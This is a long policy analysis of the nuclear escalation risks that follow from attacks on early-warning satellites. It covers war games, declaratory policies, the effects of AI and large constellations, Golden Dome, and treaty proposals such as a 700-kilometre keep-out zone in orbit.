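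A third party could also be responsible. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had broken into American military networks. According to the White House official Richard Clarke, officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear networks today. If the United States found an intruder during a confrontation with one of them, it might act against the wrong country.

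Spacecraft cause a similar difficulty. A small one can hide close to a larger satellite or among debris, according to *Space-to-Space Warfare and Proximity Operations* (Egeli, 2021). Even when an approach is well tracked, its purpose may be unclear. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) reports that the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 spent several days near a commercial radar satellite in mid-October 2026, at times within a few kilometres. LeoLabs, the company that tracked it, said its data did not establish hostile intent.

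### How alarming is a lost satellite?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the loss of its warning satellites should alarm a government. Let N mean that a nuclear attack is coming and L that the satellites are lost. Then

P(N | L) = P(L | N) P(N) / [P(L | N) P(N) + P(L | not N) P(not N)]

The left side is the chance that a nuclear attack is coming, given that the satellites have been lost. P(N) is the chance officials gave an attack before the loss. P(L | N) is the chance of losing the satellites if an attack is coming, and P(L | not N) is the chance of losing them if no attack is coming.

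Suppose officials initially put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 per cent. They think an enemy planning one would disable the satellites half the time, so P(L | N) is 0.5. If no nuclear attack is coming, they give a loss from any other cause a probability of 0.05. The chance of an attack after the loss is then

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.092

or about 9 per cent. Now suppose the enemy also has strong conventional reasons to attack the satellites, which raises 0.05 to 0.25. The same calculation gives only about 2 per cent. All these figures are invented, but they show that entanglement can make the loss of a satellite less alarming, because there are more innocent explanations, or at least non-nuclear ones.

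This counts against the simplest version of Acton's argument, but only if officials know about the conventional reasons and take them seriously. Acton's main recommendation is to teach them to do so. Their earlier beliefs also matter, as they do with a missile alarm. If officials had put the chance of a nuclear attack at 10 per cent, losing the satellites would raise that estimate to 53 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second.

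Without the satellites, officials would also have to wait longer to find out whether a nuclear attack had begun. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an attack began as soon as the satellites were lost. If officials had a second set of working satellites that would miss only one attack in 50, a few minutes without a detection would reduce that chance to 0.04 per cent, or about 1 in 2,500. Without a second set, the chance would stay near 2 per cent until enough time had passed for radars to detect an attack, which takes eight to ten minutes longer than detection by satellite.

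Conventional military reasons to attack the satellites also make such losses more common. In the example, they raise the overall chance of losing the satellites from about 5 per cent to 25 per cent. Officials would be less alarmed by each loss, but losses would be nearly five times as common. If the chance of a mistaken nuclear response rose in proportion to how likely officials thought a nuclear attack was, the total risk of a mistake would be about the same with or without those conventional reasons.

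An enemy could also exploit the ambiguity. A state planning a nuclear strike might disable the satellites during a conventional war and hope the other side would see their loss as part of that war.

The calculation does not cover the damage-limitation window. An American President could be certain that the attack on the satellites was conventional and still worry that the United States would be unable to fight a nuclear war later.

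### What have governments said they would do?

The United States has given the most explicit warning that such an attack could prompt a nuclear response. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. In 2022, the Biden administration said that nuclear weapons also helped to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects, but did not specify which, according to *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024).

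The second Trump administration does not plan a new posture review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Colby told senators the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good". In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same. The 2018 wording is therefore probably the best public guide to American policy on attacks against warning satellites, although Colby was praising the policy as a whole.

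Acton considers the 2018 threat disproportionate and thinks an enemy might dismiss it as a bluff. The enemy could then attack the satellites, expecting no nuclear response, and the President would have to either carry out the threat or show that it was empty. The wording also doesn't specify how much damage would count as an attack on warning systems. It could cover anything from disrupting one sensor for an hour to destroying the whole system.

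Russia's public policy covers attacks on warning satellites less directly. In June 2020 President Vladimir Putin signed a list of conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. They included an attack on critical government or military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response, and reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched against Russia or its allies. Putin's November 2024 revision of the policy largely kept both conditions. It also allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, where the earlier version required a threat to the state's existence.

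Neither version mentions early-warning satellites by name. Moscow could decide that losing them would disrupt its nuclear response, or that the loss was tolerable, since it relied on radars alone for several years. Outsiders cannot tell from the text which view it would take in a war.

China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has not said publicly how it would respond to an attack on its warning satellites. According to Zhao and Li, most Chinese experts have complete faith in the pledge. But the Pentagon judged in its 2023 report on China's armed forces that Chinese strategy probably included considering a nuclear strike if a conventional attack threatened the survival of China's nuclear forces or their command and control. If American officials believe the Pentagon's assessment and Chinese officials believe the pledge, each side may misjudge how the other would react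 to an attack on China's satellites.

### What happened when people played it out?

CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a space crisis exercise for the 2017 report by Harrison and colleagues. Most of the participants were familiar with space. Over a day and a half, four teams played the fictional countries Blue, Yellow, Orange and Red through three crises. Blue and Yellow had the most capable satellites.

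The second crisis began with a terrorist attack near the border between Blue and Orange. Yellow, an ally of Orange, discovered that three small objects in GEO were drifting towards the region above the crisis. It had listed them as debris from a Blue launch five years earlier. Red then told Yellow that one of the objects, a suspected weapon, had moved close to a Yellow missile-warning satellite. An ambiguous approach like this could start the escalation Acton describes.

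Blue soon moved its spacecraft to a safer distance, and no team used physical force in space in that scenario. Yellow launched cyber attacks on Blue's space-tracking ground sites and non-nuclear command systems without telling Orange. One team sent special forces to disable tracking stations on an opponent's territory. Players generally considered cyber attacks less escalatory than destroying a satellite, so they used them early and often.

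The only physical attack on satellites came in the third crisis. Blue had secretly blinded two Yellow reconnaissance satellites. Yellow kept quiet, then later steered the disabled satellites into working Blue ones. The Yellow players admitted afterwards that they had not thought about the debris. The other teams considered the attack excessive, but none responded in kind, and Blue came to support a ceasefire.

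Teams believed that attacking satellites with nuclear missions, such as early warning, was highly escalatory, but attackers found it hard to tell which satellites had those missions. Attackers considered jamming mild because its effects are temporary, but some of the teams being jammed found it as threatening as permanent damage. They reasoned that a system that had failed once could fail again at any time. In the third crisis, which included a solar storm, the target mistook one team's attack for storm damage and did not respond.

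The exercise partly supports both sides of the argument. The players were cautious about satellites, which suggests a government might leave warning satellites alone. But they also struggled to understand each other's intentions and were quick to attack ground systems. Harrison and colleagues warn that people who knew less about space might have been less cautious. Each crisis was run only once, so the exercise cannot show how often a particular decision would lead to escalation. It also did not test how a government would respond to losing a warning satellite, because Blue moved its spacecraft away.

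Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a much larger game, with 580 players, for their 2023 article *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against its opponent's nuclear command systems, and whether its own systems were vulnerable to one. Fear of vulnerability did not push players to use nuclear weapons early, which counts against a simple theory of crisis instability. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapons too much and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams also sometimes gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or automated the decision. The game covered command systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the loss of satellites.

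Governments may be less prepared than the players were. Livingstone (2026), in *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says*, describes a war-gaming report from the same year which found that the United States had no tested response to a nuclear explosion in space. Officials would have to improvise one while deciding whether a larger attack was coming.

### How strong are the objections?

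Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, reject the whole theory. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), they argue that it rests on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them, because a leader who fears for those weapons almost always has other options. They argue that starting a nuclear war against a stronger opponent would usually be the worst option, and that supporters of the theory never explain why a sensible leader would choose it.

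A direct jump from a lost satellite to a nuclear launch is hard to explain, as Kroenig and Massa argue, and Acton does not think it the most likely outcome either. He expects threats, the dispersal of missiles and conventional attacks on new targets, each of which could make nuclear use more likely later. The three therefore disagree partly about whether leaders could stop after one of those steps. Showing that nuclear use would be irrational does not rule it out, because leaders can make bad decisions when they are frightened and short of information.

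Kroenig and Massa add that dual-use systems may even strengthen stability. If attacking a warning satellite might start a nuclear war, an enemy has a strong reason not to attack it. The CSIS players' caution fits this view. Zhao and Li report that China has discovered that mixing its nuclear and conventional forces might protect the conventional ones, and is reluctant to separate them, although protection was not its original reason for mixing them. This protection works only if the enemy knows that the target has a nuclear role, and the CSIS players often did not know this.

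Radars would still detect most large attacks after the satellites were gone, so a government would probably not be completely blind. But an enemy may also have reasons to attack the radars in a conventional war. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* thought Russia could already strike the US warning radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska, which also support missile defence. According to Acton, the radar in Britain is the only American early-warning radar likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional missiles, though longer-range conventional missiles would give more of the radars that role.

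Missile submarines are a better reason for calm, because the United States could lose every warning satellite and missile silo and still retaliate from the sea. This greatly reduces crisis instability on the American side, and Acton agrees that Washington is not afraid of being disarmed today. It does less to prevent misinterpreted warning, because a government that is sure it can retaliate may still want to stop a nuclear strike on its territory. China and Russia also have missile submarines, but neither seems as confident as the United States that enough of its forces would survive.

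Leaders could also decide to wait for nuclear explosions before they respond. Acton accepts that the risk would fall if the United States or Russia relied less on launching under attack, and fall further if they gave up those plans. Waiting would prevent a nuclear launch based on a false alarm, but a government could still disperse its missiles or bomb anti-satellite sites in the meantime. Its enemy also could not be sure that it would wait, since both countries keep the ability to launch sooner.

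The last objection is that states used and threatened dual-capable systems for decades without any leader choosing nuclear escalation, as Kroenig and Massa found in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan. But no state destroyed another's warning satellite in any of those cases, so the cases cannot show how often such an attack would lead to nuclear war.

The war in Ukraine provides the closest evidence. Ukrainian drones hit the Russian warning radars at Armavir in 2024, and in June 2025 they destroyed or damaged Russian strategic bombers at their bases. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, although its published policy could have allowed it to in both cases. This shows that a nuclear power can lose part of its warning system in a conventional war without using nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow did not have to wonder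 whether a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. If American weapons had hit the same radars, Moscow would have had to consider within minutes whether an American nuclear strike would follow.

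## Do AI and large constellations make a crisis more or less stable?

AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, mainly by making governments feel they have less time. Large constellations make a small attack on warning satellites less useful, but they may push a rival towards preparing a much larger one. AI and large constellations have not yet played a major part in any crisis a government has faced, so these arguments rest mostly on physics, simulations, surveys and the history of older weapons.

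### Less time and more doubt

Christopher Stone, a former Pentagon space-policy official, argues in *Defense Dossier* (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, 2026) that each generation of weapons has left less time to decide. Early in the Cold War, a government could expect hours of warning before a bomber attack. Land-based missiles cut that to about half an hour, and submarine-launched missiles to less than 15 minutes. Stone thinks AI, hypersonic weapons and targeting from space could leave only seconds for some decisions.

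AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, so that view is too pessimistic about them. A missile from a submarine still takes several minutes to arrive, and a weapon launched from the ground still takes hours to reach GEO. Decisions in seconds are more likely in the last moments of a close approach in orbit or during a cyber attack. But AI could help an opponent find targets and plan a large attack much sooner. A government that used to count on seeing days of preparation before an attack might then have to plan for seeing only hours. If its satellites suddenly failed, it would have more reason to fear that such an attack had begun.

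AI can also make it harder to tell whether anyone ordered an action. If a Russian satellite in GEO suddenly turned towards an American warning satellite, Russian operators might have sent it there, or its software might have been avoiding debris. Stone points out that even the designers of a neural network often struggle to interpret its output, so Russian officials might be unable to give a convincing explanation in time, even if they wanted to.

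Automated systems can react to each other faster than people can step in. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Two armed guard satellites could provoke each other in a similar way, although in GEO they would usually move slowly enough for people to intervene.

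Software may also reinforce fears that officials already have. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its users fed it mostly information that fitted their suspicions. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may pick from an AI-generated list of responses that leaves out more creative ways to end a crisis.

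Beliefs about AI may affect stability as much as its real abilities do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take when adding AI to their nuclear systems depend partly on how their beliefs about AI progress compare with actual progress. A government that wrongly thought its rival was far ahead might rush a system into service before testing it properly.

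### Would anyone automate retaliation?

A government that expects to have no time to respond to an attack may want a machine to respond for it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officers had switched it on, it checked for radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected an explosion and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war was too great.

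Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so a false alarm from a satellite could not set it off. A machine that launched on warning would depend on the satellites, and its designers would have to decide what it should do if the satellites stopped working. If it did nothing, an enemy would have a good reason to blind it first, but if it launched, a software fault could start a nuclear war.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI, because new weapons were leaving too little time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz examine another possible motive for automation, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down, like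 a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

They tested this idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO defied him. In some copies, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In others, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the order was real.

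The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and about half of them read each nuclear threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz ran a third experiment with 117 Members of Parliament, who all read both nuclear threats in random order.

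An explicit nuclear threat changed public opinion in the first experiment. The share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. When a machine rather than Putin would decide, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent. Most of these results held in the second experiment, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy the threat.

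Members of Parliament reacted much less. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after Putin's nuclear threat and 39 per cent after the automated one. Automation did not significantly change that estimate or their estimate of the risk of an accident. Even so, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

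The experiments give some evidence that even a leader who did not fear losing warning satellites could gain from automating a nuclear threat. But they measure reactions to a written story. A real government would have advisers, more time to argue and serious doubts about whether the machine was switched on. None of the participants had to respond to an attack on satellites.

### What AI could do to calm a crisis

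AI could give officials more accurate warning and a little more time. Faster software could save at most a couple of minutes between detection and alert, far less than the warning time a government would lose if it lost its satellites. AI might save more time after the alert by organising the evidence while officials confer.

If a satellite failed, an AI system could compare the satellite's last data with records from others of the same design, and perhaps recognise a known software fault or the effects of a solar storm. This should be easier than judging an opponent's intentions, because the owner has detailed records of its own satellites. A government that could rule out an attack within minutes would have less reason to disperse its nuclear missiles.

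AI can also help a satellite dodge an approaching spacecraft. Dodging is one of the least dangerous responses to automate, because it harms nobody and the satellite can return to its original position. An automated counter-attack by a guard spacecraft would do harm and could not be undone.

Simulations support several of these benefits, but no one has tested them in a crisis. How a government used the tools would probably depend on how secure it felt. A government confident of surviving an attack could use the time saved to check an alarm, while one that feared losing its nuclear forces might launch sooner.

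### Could an AI lead make a disarming first strike possible?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a lead in AI could allow one country to overcome another's nuclear deterrent. The attacker would have to suppress launch on warning, destroy the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle. He expects military hardware could become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s if AI did most of the design, paperwork and project management. The leading country could then build satellites and interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles.

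To support the cost estimate, Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent. Production and launch make up the other 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI made all the research, development, sales and administration free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production and launch costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too, because much of their price covers engineering and testing. That is plausible for some parts, but the two companies' accounts don't show it for a whole satellite or missile.

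Time is another difficulty. Pimpale estimates that the leader would take two to five years to build what it needed, but puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. The lead would have to grow much longer, which could happen if better AI speeds up AI research. Software is advancing faster than he forecast, and models already often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the leader would still have to test the hardware and launch thousands of satellites.

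Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that deterrence would probably hold. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the attack against the real targets. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could use cheap countermeasures such as decoys and netting over roads, and would not need AI as good as the attacker's.

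They do allow for dangerous periods in which one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but it might not notice that software had become much better at finding its mobile launchers in data the other side was already collecting.

Warning satellites play a fairly small part in both arguments. Pimpale thinks preventing launch on warning is the attacker's most achievable task and the one that depends least on AI. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive within about ten minutes, while he thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. The satellites would detect the launches, but too late to save many of the silos. He thinks a large constellation would be much harder to destroy than today's few satellites, but even perfect detection would give leaders only the missiles'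 short flight time to respond.

Winter-Levy said AI-enhanced anti-satellite weapons might make it easier to attack warning satellites, but he thought cyber operations were the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command. Neither kind of attack would disarm the target. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

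An attacker therefore might not need to destroy the satellites, and destroying them would not disarm its opponent. The main disagreement is whether the country with better AI could find all of its rival's submarines before the rival adapted. Winter-Levy and Lalwani currently have the stronger case, because an attacker would need almost everything to work on the first attempt and Pimpale's figures do not establish the tenfold saving.

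All three expect problems even if a disarming strike remains impossible. Pimpale warns that governments may shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning once they believe AI threatens their deterrent. Winter-Levy adds that they might let lower-level officers order a launch, which would raise the risk of an accident. A government that reacted in these ways would depend more on its warning satellites, so losing them would be more dangerous.

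### Golden Dome and the temptation to attack

An attacker gains little by firing first at a large constellation, because a few interceptors can barely weaken it. The owner can take time to investigate before responding. The owner's opponent benefits too, because a government that still has early warning is less likely to launch by mistake.

This advantage shrinks if the satellites also guide missile defences, as the United States intends under Golden Dome, the programme President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most ambitious part, a constellation of interceptors that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports that Golden Dome as a whole is expected to cost $1 trillion.

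An interceptor constellation has to be large because most of it is out of range at any moment. If an interceptor can travel a distance r before the missile's engines stop, it can protect a share of the Earth's surface of roughly

r² / (4R²)

where R is the Earth's radius. For a range of 800 km, that is about 0.4 per cent, so the defender needs about 250 interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach of a launch site. Stopping 20 missiles launched together from the same area would take about 5,000. If the missiles burned out sooner and halved the interceptors' range, it would take 20,000. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, use a more detailed model and also estimate that the United States would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. They put the initial cost at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

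Missile defence works best against an enemy that has already lost most of its weapons. Suppose Russia has 300 missiles and the United States can intercept 25. The defence would make little difference if Russia launched all 300. But if an American first strike had destroyed all but 30, only five would get through. Russian planners could therefore see the tracking satellites as part of a first-strike force, and plan to disable them early in a war.

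Conventional weapons may not be enough to destroy a large constellation. According to Stein (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in Space*, Soviet designers first considered a nuclear warhead for their co-orbital weapon, then chose a conventional one because a nuclear explosion would also have disabled Soviet satellites. A conventional weapon made sense when the United States had only a few important satellites, but Russia would struggle to destroy thousands one at a time. In his 2026 paper, Stein argues that Golden Dome has led Russia to invest in nuclear weapons against large constellations. King (2026), in *Golden Dome must be ready for a nuclear attack in space*, warns that Golden Dome may tempt rivals to use a nuclear weapon.

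Golden Dome did not start the Russian programme, which the White House confirmed in February 2024, almost a year before Trump's order. *Space Nukes Are Bad* (Acton, 2024) instead blames American plans for thousands of small military satellites, and Ukraine's use of Starlink showed the value of such constellations. Russia launched Cosmos 2553, the suspected test satellite, just before it invaded Ukraine, so Ukraine's use of Starlink cannot explain that launch, but the American plans already existed. Golden Dome could still give Russia more reason to deploy the weapon.

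Russia also has ways to get past missile defences without attacking satellites. Stein reports that in May 2026 Russia tested the Sarmat missile, designed to reach the United States by the long route over the South Pole. Lair and colleagues think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures to orbital interceptors. One such countermeasure, faster-burning missiles, would not threaten anyone's early warning.

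A nuclear weapon in orbit would give both sides a reason to act first. Acton imagines a war in which Russia has just launched three of them, mainly to frighten the United States. The President considers destroying them with conventional interceptors, and Putin realises that he may lose them unless he uses them soon. Let p be the chance of a nuclear explosion in orbit if the United States waits, and q the chance of one if it attacks. If L is the damage from the explosion and D the other costs of attacking, including debris, attacking makes sense only if

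(p − q)L > D

If D is a tenth of L, an attack has to reduce the chance of an explosion by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. In Acton's story, the attack destroys all three weapons, but Russia then launches nuclear-armed missiles from the ground and explodes them in space. The attack achieves nothing, because q turns out to be 1. A President who expected that response would have little reason to attack, but in a crisis the President might overlook it or hope that Russia would back down.

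### What if five of 200 satellites fail?

A government with four warning satellites knows that losing one is serious. If it has 200 and five fail in the same week, officials can be fairly sure this is not a coincidence, but they may not know how serious it is. Suppose each satellite has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year and the failures are unrelated. The chance of losing five or more in one week is then about 1 in 500,000. An attack or a shared fault, such as a bad software update, is a much more likely explanation.

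As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a shared fault disables about five satellites once every five years, a chance of about 1 in 260 in any given week. If officials put the chance of a small attack in an ordinary week at 1 in 10,000, a fault is nearly 40 times as likely as an attack. If they put it at 1 in 50 for a week during a crisis, an attack is about five times as likely as a fault. The same five failures would therefore lead them to opposite conclusions, which is why better diagnosis of faults would be so valuable.

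The damage also depends on which satellites fail. Losing five satellites scattered across the constellation would hardly affect coverage, but losing five above the same missile field could open a short gap there.

Any fixed threshold for treating satellite losses as a nuclear threat creates problems. If the threshold is high, an opponent can attack repeatedly without crossing it. A constellation that needs 140 of its 200 satellites would still have just enough after twelve attacks that each destroyed five, and no single attack might seem worth a war. If the threshold is low, a software fault could push the government into a response it did not want. The United States leaves its threshold vague, which avoids both problems but makes it easier for an opponent to misjudge the American response.

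### When only one side has many satellites

Retaliation in kind would be very unequal if only one side had a large constellation. If Russia disabled one of 200 American warning satellites and the United States disabled one Russian satellite in return, the United States would lose half a per cent of its constellation and Russia perhaps a quarter. American officials might consider this proportionate, while officials in Moscow could see it as an attempt to blind them. To disable a quarter of the American constellation, Russia would have to disable 50 satellites, and a nuclear explosion might be its only quick way to do that.

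The side with many satellites might also feel freer to start such an exchange, because it would have less to lose. Russia relies on radar, so the imbalance is somewhat less dangerous than it appears from satellite numbers alone.

### Four cases compared

The table compares governments with few or many warning satellites, facing opponents with or without a strong lead in AI.

| Warning satellites | Opponent's AI | Main danger in a crisis | Basis for the judgement |
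|---|---|---|---|
| Few | No strong lead | Losing two or three satellites opens large gaps in warning | Geometry and known satellite numbers; the government's reaction is a matter of reasoning |
| Few | Strong lead | Fear of a disarming strike leads to launch on warning, based on a few vulnerable satellites | Mostly reasoning, with some support from Cold War history |
| Many | No strong lead | Officials misread a partial loss, or a nuclear explosion disables much of the constellation | Calculations and the 1962 nuclear test; the reaction is a matter of reasoning |
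| Many | Strong lead | The opponent uses AI to find a software flaw that all the satellites share | AI's record with ordinary software; no public evidence from warning networks |

A crisis is probably most dangerous when a government has few satellites and its opponent has a strong AI lead. Russia is closest to this position, with perhaps four working warning satellites and, in Pimpale's view, no significant AI industry. The safest case should be a government that has many satellites and faces an opponent without a strong AI lead, especially if the satellites do not also guide a missile defence that the opponent fears.

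In a crisis, a large constellation and a lead in AI might make the United States more willing to wait, but the AI lead could make Russia more willing to launch on warning. The benefit of having more satellites can be calculated fairly reliably, at least against weapons that destroy them one at a time. Estimating how much an American AI lead would frighten Russian leaders is much harder, and neither the British surveys nor the Cold War record provides enough evidence to settle the question.

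## What agreements or unilateral steps could protect warning satellites?

No treaty specifically forbids an attack on an early-warning satellite. Existing law bans nuclear weapons in orbit and nuclear tests in space, but it permits most of the other weapons and manoeuvres that threaten these satellites. New agreements could close some of these gaps, and each government could also reduce the danger on its own.

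### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Members of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. The United States and Russia belong to both treaties, but China has joined only the Outer Space Treaty.

A state can build a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and keep it on the ground without breaking the 1967 Outer Space Treaty or the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. A nuclear-armed missile that flies through space without entering orbit does not break the 1967 treaty, and American officials told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. A member can also leave the 1967 treaty with a year's notice and the test ban with three months' notice.

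Conventional weapons in orbit are legal, and so are anti-satellite missiles and lasers on the ground. Using them against another country's satellite in peacetime would normally break the UN Charter's ban on force, but flying close to the satellite would not. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden (2022), in *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit*, explain that a state keeps legal control of its satellites, so nobody else may seize or touch them. But states may not claim any part of space, so they cannot bar others from the area around their satellites. They found no case of a government claiming that a close approach had broken international law.

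American and Russian arms treaties used to ban interference with the satellites each side relied on to check compliance. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). A 1971 US-Soviet agreement, which has no end date, requires each side to tell the other immediately about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. That would help in a crisis, but the agreement does not ban interference, and China is not a party to it.

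### Votes and pledges at the United Nations

On 24 April 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit that the United States and Japan had drafted. Huber notes that 13 of the 15 members voted for it and China abstained. Russia wanted the Council to call for a ban on all weapons in space, and in May it put forward its own draft, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. The veto left Russia's duties under the 1967 treaty unchanged, but it made other governments more doubtful that Russia meant to honour them.

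Russia is still campaigning for a wider ban. In October 2026 it proposed that UN members take on legal obligations not to place weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). A joint statement with Belarus that month also raised the American Golden Dome project, as Vesti.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе* reported. The United States objects that the draft treaty from Russia and China leaves out missiles launched from the ground. Raju and Wan report that experts do not expect the United States to accept any ban that also covers missile defences. A ban would also be hard to verify, because spacecraft that can repair satellites can often disable them too.

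A ban on missile-defence weapons in orbit would be easier to check. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2021), by James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi, proposes a 15-year ban that would still allow warning and tracking sensors. Early-warning satellites can detect the realistic tests against missiles that interceptors need, and a useful system would be too large to hide. Such a ban would give Russia and China less reason to attack the sensors, but it is very unlikely while the United States is pursuing Golden Dome.

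Governments have made more progress on anti-satellite tests. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same. The vote was 155 to 9, with Russia and China against and India abstaining. By late 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, but not Russia, China or India, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed satellites in such tests. China complained that the resolution did not cover developing, deploying or using the weapons. The criticism is fair, because a state can keep the pledge and still own a large arsenal.

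The last known test of the kind the pledge covers was Russia's in November 2021. The weapon that China reportedly tested in October 2026 was already in orbit, so the pledge would not have covered it even if China had signed up. The pledge could still be valuable for satellites in GEO, because an attacker would take a large risk by relying on a missile that had never hit a target there. But the pledge allows test flights that hit nothing, such as China's in 2013.

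Advance notice of launches would make them less alarming. In 1995 Russia mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile, and warnings reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. Russia has agreements to exchange launch notices with the United States and China, but as of 2021 the United States and China had none with each other. None of the agreements covered rockets that enter space without reaching orbit, including those used in some anti-satellite tests. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose that all three countries give 24 hours' notice of every space launch and of missile tests beyond 500 km. A government whose satellites had been damaged would then have one less reason to mistake a test for an attack.

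### A 700-kilometre keep-out zone

Raju and Wan recommend a promise not to attack or disrupt the satellites that serve nuclear command and warning. Nobody could check such a promise until someone broke it, but a keep-out zone around these satellites would add a rule that satellite trackers could check every day.

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose that China, Russia and the United States agree not to manoeuvre their satellites within 700 km of one another's declared satellites in GEO and in the highly elliptical orbits that Russia's warning satellites use. A state could still send a satellite through one of these 700 km zones to reach a new position, but it would have to give 24 hours' notice, stay at least 250 km from the protected satellite and leave as soon as it reasonably could. It could have only one satellite at a time in another country's zones.

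The one-satellite limit may be the most valuable part of the proposal. Today an attacker could move weapons close to several warning satellites over months and call each move routine. Under the agreement, the second spacecraft to enter an American zone would break the rules, regardless of its stated purpose.

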